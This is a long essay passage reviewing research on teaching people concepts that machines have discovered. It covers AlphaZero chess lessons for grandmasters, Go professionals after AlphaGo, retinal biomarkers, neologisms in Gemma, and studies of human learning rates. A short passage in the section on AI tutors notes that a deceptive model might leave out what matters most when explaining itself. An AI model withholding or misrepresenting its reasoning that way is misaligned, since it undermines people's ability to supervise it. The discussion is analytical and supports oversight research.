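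They measure complexity by the number of rules a learner would have to choose among. With the building blocks in this game, each extra clause multiplies that number by 32. They judged from the written answers that the online volunteers could cope with two clauses, or about 1,000 possible rules, and the students with four, or about a million. The full rule for winning in three has seven clauses, or about 34 billion possible rules.

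These figures would matter more to someone trying to discover the rule than to someone reading it. A reader doesn't have to search through 34 billion rules, because the right one is on the screen. A simpler explanation is that seven clauses are too many to remember after a short lesson. The limits of two and four also come from the same participants whose scores they are supposed to explain, so the window needs testing on new people and new games before anyone relies on it.

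The idea of a pair shows how much work a good concept can save. An earlier program from the same laboratory learned to win without it. Its rule for a two-move win is, in effect, to find a move after which every reply leaves you able to win at once. To apply that rule, a player has to imagine each reply, whereas a player who knows about pairs only has to count them. The three-move rule could become similarly short for someone who recognised two-move wins at a glance, since it amounts to making a threat that forces the opponent into a position where the player has a two-move win. The participants had only about an hour in total, which gave them no chance to reach that stage.

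### Teaching in the right order, and automatically

Ai and colleagues suggested splitting a complex strategy into small lessons. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai and Langer (2022) then examined how the order of lessons and machine-learned explanations affect understanding. One task led people towards merge sort, which sorts a list efficiently by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. The same group later reported that the explanations helped people rediscover it.

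In that later paper, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), Ai, Langer and colleagues had language models write the explanations, because expert teachers could become the bottleneck if machines discover concepts by the thousand. In the earlier studies, experts had written templates by hand to turn each program's rules into English, and they had to start again for every new subject.

The lesson taught participants to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault. If one of eight gates in a circuit is broken, a test that splits them into two groups of four yields one bit of information whatever the result. A test that separates one gate from the other seven yields only 0.54 bits on average, because it will probably leave seven gates to check. After lessons on circuits, participants had to choose tests for circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, all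 of which reward the same strategy.

Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also saw explanations from the language models, and 42 saw short explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly in any of the three subjects. Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those with expert explanations later did better on circuits than either of the other groups, by about one standard deviation. But the researchers looked for this after the main result had come out negative, and the groups compared were small, so the finding justifies testing short explanations again but doesn't prove that they work.

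The language models misjudged how well the explanations would teach people. They rated the machine-written explanations above the kind of hand-written templates that had helped people in earlier studies, which they marked down for lacking context and depth. The experts' explanations in the new trial were brief and stuck to the central rule, while the machine-written ones were longer and better organised. Some of the machine-written explanations scored highly but ignored the structure of the circuit, and the researchers had to remove them by hand. The models date from early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so newer models may well write better lessons, but the only way to know would be to test the lessons on people.

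*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) suggests that machines that do science could investigate systems too complicated for people to study unaided. None of the controlled trials above shows whether people could learn what such machines found, because the trials taught only strategies that people already knew. Roycroft was learning something new to everyone, but he worked from a table, without a teacher.

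## Teaching people what neural networks have learned

Roycroft could look up the best move in any position of his ending, but the table didn't show him what different positions had in common. A neural network that plays chess well has to rely on these similarities, because there are far too many positions to store. It should therefore contain concepts that a person could learn. But the network holds these concepts as numbers, so researchers have to find a concept before they can teach it.

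In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from a neural network and taught them to chess champions. The paper is the published version of the AlphaZero study mentioned earlier. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the trained network, so the program rediscovered much of what people knew. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already know.

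### Comparing a chosen plan with a rejected one

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search follows promising lines of play several moves ahead. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, *v*, of the same length. Multiplying each number in *z* by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, *v* · *z*, for how strongly the concept is present.

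They find the weights by comparing the line of play AlphaZero chose with a worse line that it considered. If it chose the first line because that line leads to more of something, such as active pieces, the score should be higher along the chosen line at every step *t*:

*v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub> (chosen line) > *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub> (rejected line)

They reverse the inequality for plans that avoid something. They skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between the two lines may be arbitrary.

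Suppose *z* had only three numbers, and the chosen line led to (2, 5, 1) and the rejected one to (2, 1, 3). Weights of (0, 1, 0) would separate the two lines with scores of 5 and 1, but many other weights would also separate them. Schut and colleagues take the weights with the smallest total size, which tends to make most of them zero. They also add comparisons with rejected lines that branch off later in the plan. In a layer with 16,384 numbers, each extra comparison rules out more sets of weights and makes the selected set less likely to mix several unrelated ideas.

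They searched two of the network's last layers. When they fed the network positions from AlphaZero's games, the numbers in one layer varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. In the other layer the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. This is a rough sign that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports a related pattern in another network that plays at grandmaster level. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may still contain those concepts in a form that the test can't detect.

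### Two filters

Most directions found in this way are useless for teaching. Some represent ideas that players already have, and others apply to only one position. To find more useful ones, Schut and colleagues chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61% against the other, so the differences between them were things the program had learned late in training.

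They then tested whether each candidate could be taught to another network. For each, they collected prototypes, positions in which the same weights explain AlphaZero's choice. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level on that concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

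The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from patterns typical of human games, and again from patterns typical of AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if the AlphaZero patterns gave the smaller error for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 survived both filters.

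The 97.6% does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn, because many of the rejected candidates were not useful concepts and no person took part in either filter. A concept that is easy for an earlier AlphaZero may be hard for a human, or the reverse. The novelty filter has a similar weakness, since it compares AlphaZero with what grandmasters have played, and players may know an idea but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

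### Lessons for four champions

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, were the pupils in the final test. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two studied the same ones. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best lines of play, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

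| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues puts the fourth player's final score at 44%, which is 7 out of 16.)

One grandmaster seems to have learned a concept that involves quiet moves preparing an unusual sacrifice much later. In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, and then retreats it to that square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The same sacrifice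 would lose if the pawn had not moved. In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a modest queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king, which players learn to avoid. The grandmaster called this plan "not natural". They solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

The preprint also describes an unsuccessful attempt to teach a concept about positions where one side has more space for its pieces but less material. Players named AlphaZero's move in such puzzles but did not choose it. A player could understandably see the idea and still not trust it, because having fewer pieces is a definite loss, while the benefit of extra space may not appear for many moves.

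Both examples use ideas that chess players already have, such as weakening a king's defences or giving up material for activity. AlphaZero differs mainly in when it uses them. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, whereas AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. One of Roycroft's respondents had run into the same problem with the queen ending, where the manoeuvres were all familiar but the rule for choosing among them was missing. In AlphaZero's case, players were able to learn at least part of such a rule.

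### How much the scores prove

The grandmasters solved 11 more puzzles after the lessons than before. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight rises, three ties and two falls adding up to 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.3, however the gains are distributed. The average gain is therefore less than three standard errors from zero, not the seven that the published figures imply. A cruder check also suggests weaker evidence than those figures do. If scores on each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time.

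The study also had no control group for the grandmasters. It had one for the student networks, some of which studied random positions, so the researchers could separate the effect of a particular concept from the effect of general practice. Someone who has just seen a dozen strange moves by AlphaZero may simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that players at this level search for non-obvious ideas anyway. They could have tested this by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and comparing the gains.

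The researchers also didn't retest the players months later, so the study can't show whether the concepts lasted or affected anyone's tournament play. Because only AlphaZero's move counted as correct, a player who found a different but equally strong move got no credit.

However, each grandmaster saw only four solved examples per concept, with no explanation in words. If even half the gain came from learning the concepts, they learned fast. But they were among the best players alive, and the filters had selected concepts that at least one kind of learner picked up quickly. The result is good evidence that people can learn some of M minus H, but it doesn't show how much.

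### A larger trial with a control group

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues ran a trial with 1,155 participants and a control group. Each participant made ten moves through a network of 12 points, gaining or losing points on each link. Most people take the best reward at each step, which earns up to 200 points a move and 2,000 in total. The best strategy is to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach a region where every move earns 400, for a total of 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points.

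A small neural network discovered the strategy in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 such puzzles. In the 15 groups without machines, only one of the 600 participants discovered it, and four others learned it from that person.

Each group had five generations of eight players. In another 15 groups, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. Players in later generations could see some previous players' scores, choose one player to learn from, and watch and copy that player's moves on four puzzles. They did not know whether they were watching a person or a machine. They then solved new puzzles alone, so they could not succeed by repeating a memorised route.

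The strategy spread easily. Over the four later generations, players in the groups that had started with machines scored about 310 points more on average than players in the other groups. In the last generation, which had only human teachers, they were still about 230 points ahead. In nine of the 15 groups, at least one player in every generation used the strategy. In the other six, people learned it from the machines and then lost it.

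Practice alone can't explain the improvement, since the control groups practised too. But the strategy is much simpler than a chess plan. It fits in a short sentence, and the researchers already knew it because they had designed the puzzles around it. In pilot experiments, people discovered simpler strategies without help, and they could neither learn nor pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. Brinkmann and colleagues had to adjust the difficulty until the strategy was hard to find but easy to copy. The trial shows that such strategies exist, but we can't infer from it how common they are among what machines discover.

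### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go professionals began to study with programs stronger than themselves without anyone first selecting concepts that could be taught. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) assessed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared this with the chance if the player had made KataGo's preferred move instead. If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance and the professional's gave 52%, the professional's move scored 97 out of 100.

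The quality of play in Go changed little over 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Choi and colleagues found a gain of more than half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release in early 2017, according to *Computers and chess masters*, a study of how AI has affected elite chess players. The gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

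Professionals might have improved only by memorising the programs' openings. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways. When they left out the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed a similar improvement. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because a player could have memorised a different program's choice or KataGo's second-best move. The improvement in moves 21 to 50 is harder to explain by memorisation, because by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that had never occurred before. Players also got better at answering an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommended line, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

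Together these results make it unlikely that memorised openings explain the whole improvement. Players may still have memorised short sequences for one corner of the board and used them in positions that were new as a whole. But choosing the right corner sequence for a new position takes judgement, and if players have improved at that, they have learned something that carries over to new cases.

Shin and colleagues also looked at the first move in each game that departed from all earlier games. Before superhuman programs, such moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60. New moves also began to appear earlier in the game. To check whether players were just copying new moves from programs, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if they had been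 played before 2016. The trend towards earlier new moves hardly changed.

Other things besides better programs changed in Go after 2016, so a rise in the quality of human play doesn't prove that people learned from the programs. *Computers and chess masters* reports the best evidence that they did, which is another study by Shin and colleagues. Go players who had no access to the new programs while serving in the South Korean army did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but the comparison makes a general improvement in human play a less likely explanation for the rise.

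People had already been moving slowly towards the programs' style. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a replay of 300 years of human games, in which players' moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor. The match rate then rose steeply from 2017. Since the quality of play had been flat between 1950 and 2016, this suggests that professionals learn from machines far faster than they make the same discoveries themselves. The optimistic reply to premise 4 depends on a difference like this.

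The levelling off is less encouraging, because professionals' improvement slowed while the programs were still far ahead. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185 and says that no human has exceeded 3,900. On that scale, a gap of 1,285 points means the human would win about one game in 1,600. Perhaps professionals soon learned the few most valuable ideas, and what remained was a long list of slightly better judgements that are hardly worth learning one at a time, as the remarks by KataGo's developer would suggest. They may also have needed better teaching than a program that displays its preferred moves and estimated chances of winning.

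### Signs that eye doctors had never noticed

In a clear case from medicine, experts learned to see something new. Neural networks can tell whether a photograph of a retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, comes from a man or a woman, which ophthalmologists could not do. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained such a network and, from images showing what influenced its output, formed 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ. When they tested all 14 on new photographs, nine showed a difference, and five of those held up when retested on further photographs. Men's retinas, for example, had longer blood vessels with more branches and a darker area around the optic nerve.

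The researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists. According to the abstract reprinted in *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers for patient sex* (2023), the doctors did no better than chance before the training, and no better than 31 people without their expertise. Afterwards they did much better, with an effect of 2.63 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of research on teaching.

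Doctors don't need a photograph of the retina to find out a patient's sex, so the skill has no practical value in itself, but it makes a good test because the right answers are known and years of experience had not helped doctors learn it. Delavari and colleagues put the signs into words and checked them before teaching anyone, so their pupils didn't have to infer the pattern from a handful of examples, as the grandmasters did. However, people did the translating. If every machine concept needs a research team to form hypotheses and test them on two new sets of data, the researchers' time will limit how fast others can learn.

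Finding signs worth teaching may also be slow. In *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods*, Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues reviewed programs that search retinal images for abnormalities without being told what to look for. These programs can find signs of disease that specialists already recognise, but they favour clearly outlined features with strong contrast and still have trouble with less distinct ones. A sign that specialists have overlooked for decades is probably one of the less distinct ones.

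### Letting the model describe its own concept

Two proposals from Google DeepMind would have the machine do more of the translating. One builds on the case for giving machine concepts new words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a follow-up to their earlier paper, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words, or neologisms, to Gemma, a small language model, and then asked it what they meant.

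A language model represents each word by a list of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues added one new word, with its own list, to the language model Gemma and kept the rest of the model fixed. They collected questions followed by a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and paired them with answers that shared a property, such as being one sentence long. They trained the new word's numbers until the word made Gemma produce answers with that property.

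Next they asked Gemma 12 questions about the word, such as what answers of this type are like, and had a stronger model summarise the replies as an instruction. They checked the instruction by putting it in place of the word and measuring whether it had the same effect. They did the same with one-word synonyms that Gemma suggested. The table gives the effect as a share of the difference between Gemma's usual answers and the example answers, so 100% means Gemma's answers matched the examples on the measured feature.

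| What the example answers had in common | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Very long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the descriptions worked nearly as well as the words. This is surprising because Gemma had been given only examples of the answers, never a description of them. One exception was the habit of saying "like", which Gemma could follow perfectly but could hardly describe, much as a fluent speaker may use a grammatical rule without being able to state it.

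A description that works for a machine can also mislead a person. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word they had trained to produce one-sentence answers, it suggested "lack". When they then asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers dropped from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would guess that "lack" means "brief". The synonym passes the researchers' test, which measures only whether a description works on a model, but it would teach a person nothing about the concept.

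The experiments did not involve human learners, and most of the concepts were already familiar to people. The one closest to a machine concept covered answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. After training with a new word for this concept, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it had only five examples to imitate. The published tests of descriptions cover only the seven simple concepts, so we don't know whether Gemma could explain this harder one, or whether a person could learn to recognise such answers from the explanation.

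Training a new word also requires examples of the concept, so somebody has to find the concept first. For AlphaZero, that would mean searching through its chosen and rejected lines of play, then applying the filters. AlphaZero doesn't use language, so a language model would have to learn the concept before it could talk about it.

### A tutor that asks questions

The other proposal is to have a language model teach its concepts through conversation. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* contrasts this approach, which it calls agentic interpretability, with opening up a model and studying its parts. The model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it. Over many exchanges, it estimates what the person knows and where they are confused, and chooses its next explanation accordingly.

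The paper describes a hypothetical chess program that can also converse. For a player who understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, the program would start from sacrifices, introduce a concept under a label such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles just beyond what the player could solve alone, and answer questions about moves that didn't work. The grandmasters had none of this help, but Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it would refute them, which would help players learn why a tempting alternative fails.

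This could greatly increase the human learning rate, since a model can teach any number of people at once and adapt to each of them. So far it is only a proposal, with no experiment on teaching machine concepts. Trials of AI tutors in school and university subjects offer some indirect evidence, but those tutors teach existing human knowledge and can check their lessons against textbooks.

A model's account of itself may also be wrong. The paper says that models often can't explain why they do well on some tasks and badly on others. A model acting as a tutor could therefore give a clear, well-adapted lesson on a concept that plays no part in its decisions. The paper also concedes that a deceptive model might leave out what matters most, and recommends inspecting a model's workings directly where safety is at stake. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants AI to be legible so that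 people can supervise it. Inspection could still help with the teaching. For instance, researchers could disable part of the model during a lesson, ask it to explain what has changed, and compare its answer with what they did.

### Checking that someone has learned the concept

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes the test mentioned earlier, in which learners predict how a machine's concept applies to new cases. The researcher compares each guess with *f*(*x*), the machine's answer for case *x*. If a model tends to prefer flowery writing, for example, the learner would read new passages and predict which ones the model will rate highly. If researchers can't compute *f*, they can measure whether the learner gets better at a task where the concept should help, such as winning chess games. King favours a demanding version for science, in which people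 taught by an AI must solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before.

The new test cases should include both long plain passages and short flowery ones. If the flowery passages are also the longest, a learner who mistakenly thinks the model favors long passages will get full marks.

The test should also include cases where the concept doesn't apply. Suppose it has 20 chess positions, and one of AlphaZero's odd-looking plans works in ten of them and fails in the other ten. A player who has learned when to use the plan might choose it in eight of the positions where it works and two where it fails, making 16 correct decisions. A player who has only learned to prefer odd-looking plans might choose it in eight positions of each kind, making ten correct decisions, no better than tossing a coin. If the test had included only the ten positions where the plan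 works, both players would have scored eight out of ten.

The grandmasters' final test was closer to the second kind. Every puzzle was an example of one of the concepts they had studied. They had to work out which of three or four concepts was relevant, but the test included no positions where a natural move was best and AlphaZero's kind of idea would have been a mistake. Adding such positions would have helped to show whether the grandmasters had learned the concepts or had just become more willing to play strange moves.

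A learner's sense of having understood can't replace such a test. After seeing AlphaZero's solution to one puzzle, a grandmaster called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". Following a solution is much easier than finding one, because the solution shows which of some thirty or forty legal moves matters. A conversation with a tutor may give the learner an even stronger sense of understanding, since the tutor fits each explanation to what the learner finds convincing.

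A written explanation can also leave out something a person is able to do. When Brinkmann and colleagues asked players to describe their strategy, between about 30% and 50% of those in each later generation of the groups that began with machines mentioned accepting losses. A player who doesn't mention this may still play well.

A learner can also predict the machine's move without choosing it themselves. The grandmasters who named AlphaZero's move in the puzzles about space, but then chose another, failed because they were tested on their own choice. They might have passed if they had been asked which move AlphaZero would choose. A person supervising a program mostly needs to anticipate what it will do and understand the purpose of its actions, and can do both while preferring a different move.

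## How fast individuals learn new concepts

The grandmasters studied three or four concepts each, and the ophthalmologists learned a handful of signs. Those lessons were too short to show how many machine-discovered concepts a person could learn in a year. Research on schoolwork, vocabulary and chess gives a rough idea, because it covers people learning established concepts over months or decades.

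How fast people learn a new concept depends heavily on how well it fits what they already think. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, distinguish two kinds of learning. In knowledge enrichment, people add beliefs that they can express with the concepts they have, as when they learn the habits of an unfamiliar animal. In conceptual change, they have to revise the concepts themselves. For example, a child who thinks the earth is flat has to revise their concept of "down" to understand that it is round, because otherwise they would expect people on the far side to fall off.

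### Seven attempts per component

The largest body of evidence on adding knowledge comes from Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*. They analysed 1.3 million answers from 6,946 students who practised maths, science or languages on a computer, at levels from late elementary school to college. They divided each subject into knowledge components, which are small pieces of knowledge that a student can reuse in many problems. For example, a student has to know that multiplication comes before subtraction to work out 30 − 2 × 8, but not to work out 2 × 8 − 30, where going from left to right gives the correct answer. A student who has learned the rule can apply it to sums they have never seen, so it counts as a small concept in the sense used here.

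Most students had heard a lecture or read a text before they began to practise, but they still answered only about 65% of the questions correctly at first. Each attempt, with feedback, raised this by about 2.5 percentage points. Koedinger and colleagues counted 80% correct as mastery. To estimate how many attempts this takes, they measured performance in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, and assumed that every attempt adds the same amount:

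attempts needed = (log-odds at 80% − log-odds at the start) / gain per attempt

With the median values from the 27 datasets, this comes to (1.39 − 0.64) / 0.09, or about eight attempts. When Koedinger and colleagues calculated it separately for each dataset, the median was 7.24 attempts.

They had hoped to identify fast learners and find out what made them fast. Instead they found that students differed greatly in what they knew at the start and very little in how quickly they improved:

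| Student's rank | Attempts needed, if students differ only in starting knowledge | Attempts needed, if students differ only in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 13.1 | 7.9 |
| 75th percentile | 3.7 | 6.9 |

Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found a similar pattern among more than 15,000 students studying six topics in school mathematics, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*. All three work for the company that makes the tutoring software. In the topic where students differed most, the gap in learning speed between the 25th and 75th percentiles was about a quarter of the average.

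These figures leave out part of what most people mean by learning fast. Skycak points out in *Critique of Paper* that they measure only what students gain from practice. If one student learns a lot from the opening lecture and another learns almost nothing, the calculation treats the difference as starting knowledge.

The small spread in speed also depends on which attempts researchers include. Some students tried a component a few times and others hundreds of times. Since learning curves usually flatten, a long record makes the same learner look slower. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis using only each student's first ten attempts at each component. In the 20 datasets where this was possible, the spread in speed rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting knowledge hardly changed. The typical speed also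 rose, from 0.088 to 0.126 log-odds per attempt.

If we apply that increase to the typical spread, a student at the 25th percentile of speed would need about nine attempts to get from 65% to 80%, and one at the 75th about five. That difference is much bigger than one attempt, but still less than a factor of two. In the original analysis, the spread in speed between components was about seven times the spread between students. So how fast people could learn machine-discovered concepts probably depends more on the concepts than on who is learning them.

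### From attempts to concepts per year

How many components people learn in a year also depends on how much they practise. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* estimates that general chemistry students do about 1,300 practice tasks if their mathematics is relatively weak and about 1,570 if it is stronger. At 7.24 attempts per component, that is enough practice to master roughly 180 to 220 components. Someone who took ten such courses a year could master about 2,000, or five or six a day.

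This is probably too optimistic for machine-discovered concepts. Students start at 65% partly because teachers have already explained the material and partly because they have met similar ideas before. A learner who started at 20% and improved at the same rate would need about 31 attempts to reach 80%, so the same amount of practice would cover only about 450 concepts a year. The real figure could be lower still, because students who get 80% of practice questions right may forget some of what they learned and score lower a year later.

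The students also learned under favourable conditions. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The myth of the fast learner*, Koedinger stresses that they were answering questions and getting immediate feedback. A chess program could teach its own concepts this way by marking a player's answers in thousands of positions. Immediate feedback would be harder to arrange for a concept about, say, which drugs cause harm after ten years, because nobody could mark the answers to new cases straight away.

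### New words

*How Many Words Do We Know* (Brysbaert et al., 2016) estimates that an average 20-year-old American knows 42,000 lemmas, or almost six new ones a day from birth. A lemma is a dictionary headword, so "walk", "walks" and "walked" count as one. Between 20 and 60, people learn another 6,000. Brysbaert and colleagues describe this as about one every two days, but over 40 years it is closer to one every two and a half.

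Vocabulary growth seems to slow throughout adult life. *Prevalence norms for 40,777 Catalan words* reports that the share of words people knew rose by 3.8 percentage points between the ages of 20 and 30, but by only 0.6 points between 60 and 70. That is about one new word every two or three days for people in their twenties, and one every two weeks for people in their sixties. The study compared different people at each age, so some of the pattern may come from differences between generations.

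Adults can learn words faster than these figures show, but most already know nearly all the words they come across, and few try to learn more. Someone who starts a law degree or takes up sailing will learn new terms much faster than one every two and a half days.

The totals also overstate how many concepts people have. The 42,000 lemmas come from only 11,100 word families, such as "help", "helpful" and "helpless". Someone who knows one member of a family needs to learn little more to understand the rest. Brysbaert and colleagues also warn that a person may know nothing about a word except that it exists.

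### Fifty thousand chunks

Chess masters can look briefly at a position from a game and put the pieces back far more accurately than weaker players. Chase and Simon (1973) argued that masters don't simply have better memories, because they lose their advantage when the pieces stand in random places. In a real game they recognise familiar chunks. (Chase and Simon's own master was Hans Berliner, who four years later failed to beat Thompson's endgame program.)

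Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin then estimated how many chunks a master must know. The usual figure is 50,000, but nobody has counted them. Gobet explains in *Chunks* that Simon and Gilmartin simulated a player's memory on a computer and extrapolated from the results, which gave a range of 10,000 to 100,000.

If a player takes ten years to become a master, learning 50,000 chunks means learning about 14 a day. The full range is 3 to 27 a day. If those ten years include 10,000 hours of practice, a common estimate for reaching expert level, the player learns about five chunks an hour.

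Most of these chunks are not yet concepts, so people learn concepts more slowly than this rate suggests. The concept of a fork applies wherever one piece attacks two others. Counting every square it could stand on, a knight can attack a pair of squares in 836 ways. Someone who understands forks can recognise all of them, including those they have never seen, while someone who only memorises arrangements would need hundreds of chunks to do the same. Players remember positions less well when the board appears in mirror image, which suggests that many of a master's chunks are tied to particular squares.

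People can also learn chunks without understanding them. *In search of templates* describes two people who knew almost nothing about chess and practised memorising positions for 15 sessions. They remembered more and more pieces, in larger and larger chunks, although the training taught them to recall positions, not to play well. A chunk becomes a concept in the sense used here only when it helps a player decide what to do, or predict what will happen, in a new position.

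So 14 a day is a poor estimate of how fast people learn concepts, but it does suggest that a person can store a very large number of patterns over years of practice. If KataGo's developer is right that the Go programs' advantage consists mostly of many small judgements, a dedicated player could learn a good share of them through exposure alone.

### Giving up an old idea

In all these examples, learners mostly build on what they know. Conceptual change is harder, and psychologists disagree about what it involves. Shtulman and Valcarcel describe three main accounts.

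Susan Carey thinks people redraw the boundaries between concepts. A child who understands density has split an earlier idea of heaviness into weight and density, and one who understands that plants are alive has merged plants and animals, which used to seem quite different, into one group. Michelene Chi thinks people move a concept into another category. Many students think of heat as a substance that flows into objects and stays there, and they have to start thinking of it as a process. Stella Vosniadou thinks people revise basic assumptions that many of their other beliefs depend on, such as the assumption that the ground doesn't move.

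On all three accounts, a learner who only adds the new fact to their old beliefs will misunderstand it. Someone who thinks of heat as a substance will take "metal conducts heat well" to mean that the substance moves through metal easily. They can repeat the sentence and may pass a test on it, but still expect a coat to produce its own warmth.

### What a physics course changes

Mechanics is the best-studied case. Many people believe that a moving object carries a force that gradually runs out, whereas in Newton's physics an object keeps moving unless a force acts on it. The Force Concept Inventory is a multiple-choice test in everyday language whose wrong answers reflect beliefs like these. Students can't pass it just by remembering formulas.

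Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students, who took this test or an earlier version before and after the course. To compare classes that began at different levels, Hake used the normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved:

*g* = (final score − initial score) / (100 − initial score)

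The 14 courses that relied mainly on lectures had an average gain of 0.23. In the other 48, students worked through ideas actively and got immediate feedback from classmates or teachers, and the average gain was 0.48. So a class that began with 40% correct would reach about 54% with lectures and 69% with interactive teaching.

Hake didn't assign students to courses at random, and admits that asking teachers for their results favours outstanding courses. Teachers whose students hardly improve seldom report it. But this bias should have raised the figures for lecture courses too, and results published later show the same advantage for interactive teaching.

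Even the better figure is low, given that Newton published these laws in 1687 and teachers have had more than three centuries to work out how to explain them. After a whole course, the average interactive class had closed less than half the gap between its first score and a perfect one, and none of the 62 courses reached a gain of 0.7. If learning a machine-discovered concept means giving up an equally strong belief, it will probably take months, even with a good teacher.

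### Intuitions that survive

Students who learn a scientific idea may still keep their old one. Shtulman and Valcarcel asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as possible. For half of the statements, science and everyday intuition give the same answer, as with "A moving bullet loses speed", which is true. For the other half, they give different answers, as with "A moving bullet loses force", which sounds true but isn't. In mechanics, the students got 78% of the first kind right but only 50% of the second, the level expected by chance. Across all ten fields, they also took 0.44 seconds longer to judge statements that conflict with intuition.

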